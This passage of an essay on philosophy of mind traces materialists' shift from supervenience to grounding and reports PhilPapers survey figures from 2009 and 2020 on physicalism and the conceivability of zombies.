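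According to Crawford, a decade of intensive research then showed that most forms of mental-physical supervenience are compatible with rival views, even substance dualism. Kim also argued that a mind not reduced to the physical would have no effects. Meanwhile, arguments against materialism returned with Kripke in the early 1970s, Nagel in 1974, Jackson in 1982 and Chalmers in 1996. This revival had something to do with tools that materialists also used. Kripke's distinction between what is necessary and what we can know by reasoning let materialists say that hunger is a brain state even though nobody could work this out from the words. It also let dualists ask whether there is a possible world with our physics and no hunger. Philosophers who thought necessity came only from scientific laws and the meanings of words could hardly have stated that question.

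From about 2009, many materialists turned to grounding for the connection that supervenience had failed to supply. They changed how they stated their view because they had found that their old definition also fit some of their opponents' views. The change didn't follow any discovery about the brain, so Papineau's kind of explanation doesn't apply to it.

### What philosophers say they believe

The evidence for the earlier changes comes from published work, because nobody polled philosophers in 1925 or 1960. David Bourget and Chalmers have since run two large surveys through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. In 2009, 931 members of 99 leading departments responded, and in 2020 a broader group of 1,785 philosophers did. One question was "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Another asked whether zombies are inconceivable, conceivable but not metaphysically possible, or metaphysically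 possible. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | 56.5 | 51.9 |
| Non-physicalism | 27.1 | 32.1 |
| Zombies are inconceivable | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| Zombies are conceivable but not possible | 35.6 | 36.5 |
| Zombies are metaphysically possible | 23.3 | 24.4 |

The remaining respondents gave other answers, for example that the question was unclear or that they were undecided. Support for physicalism fell by nearly five percentage points between the surveys, but the two groups of respondents differed, so this is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

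The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes physicalism as "a near-universal position" within cognitive science and philosophy. That isn't true of philosophers, about a third of whom rejected physicalism in 2020, though it may be true of cognitive scientists, whom these surveys didn't cover. More than twice as many philosophers think that zombies are conceivable but impossible as think that they are inconceivable. If most people in both groups are materialists, a posteriori materialism is now more popular than the a priori kind.
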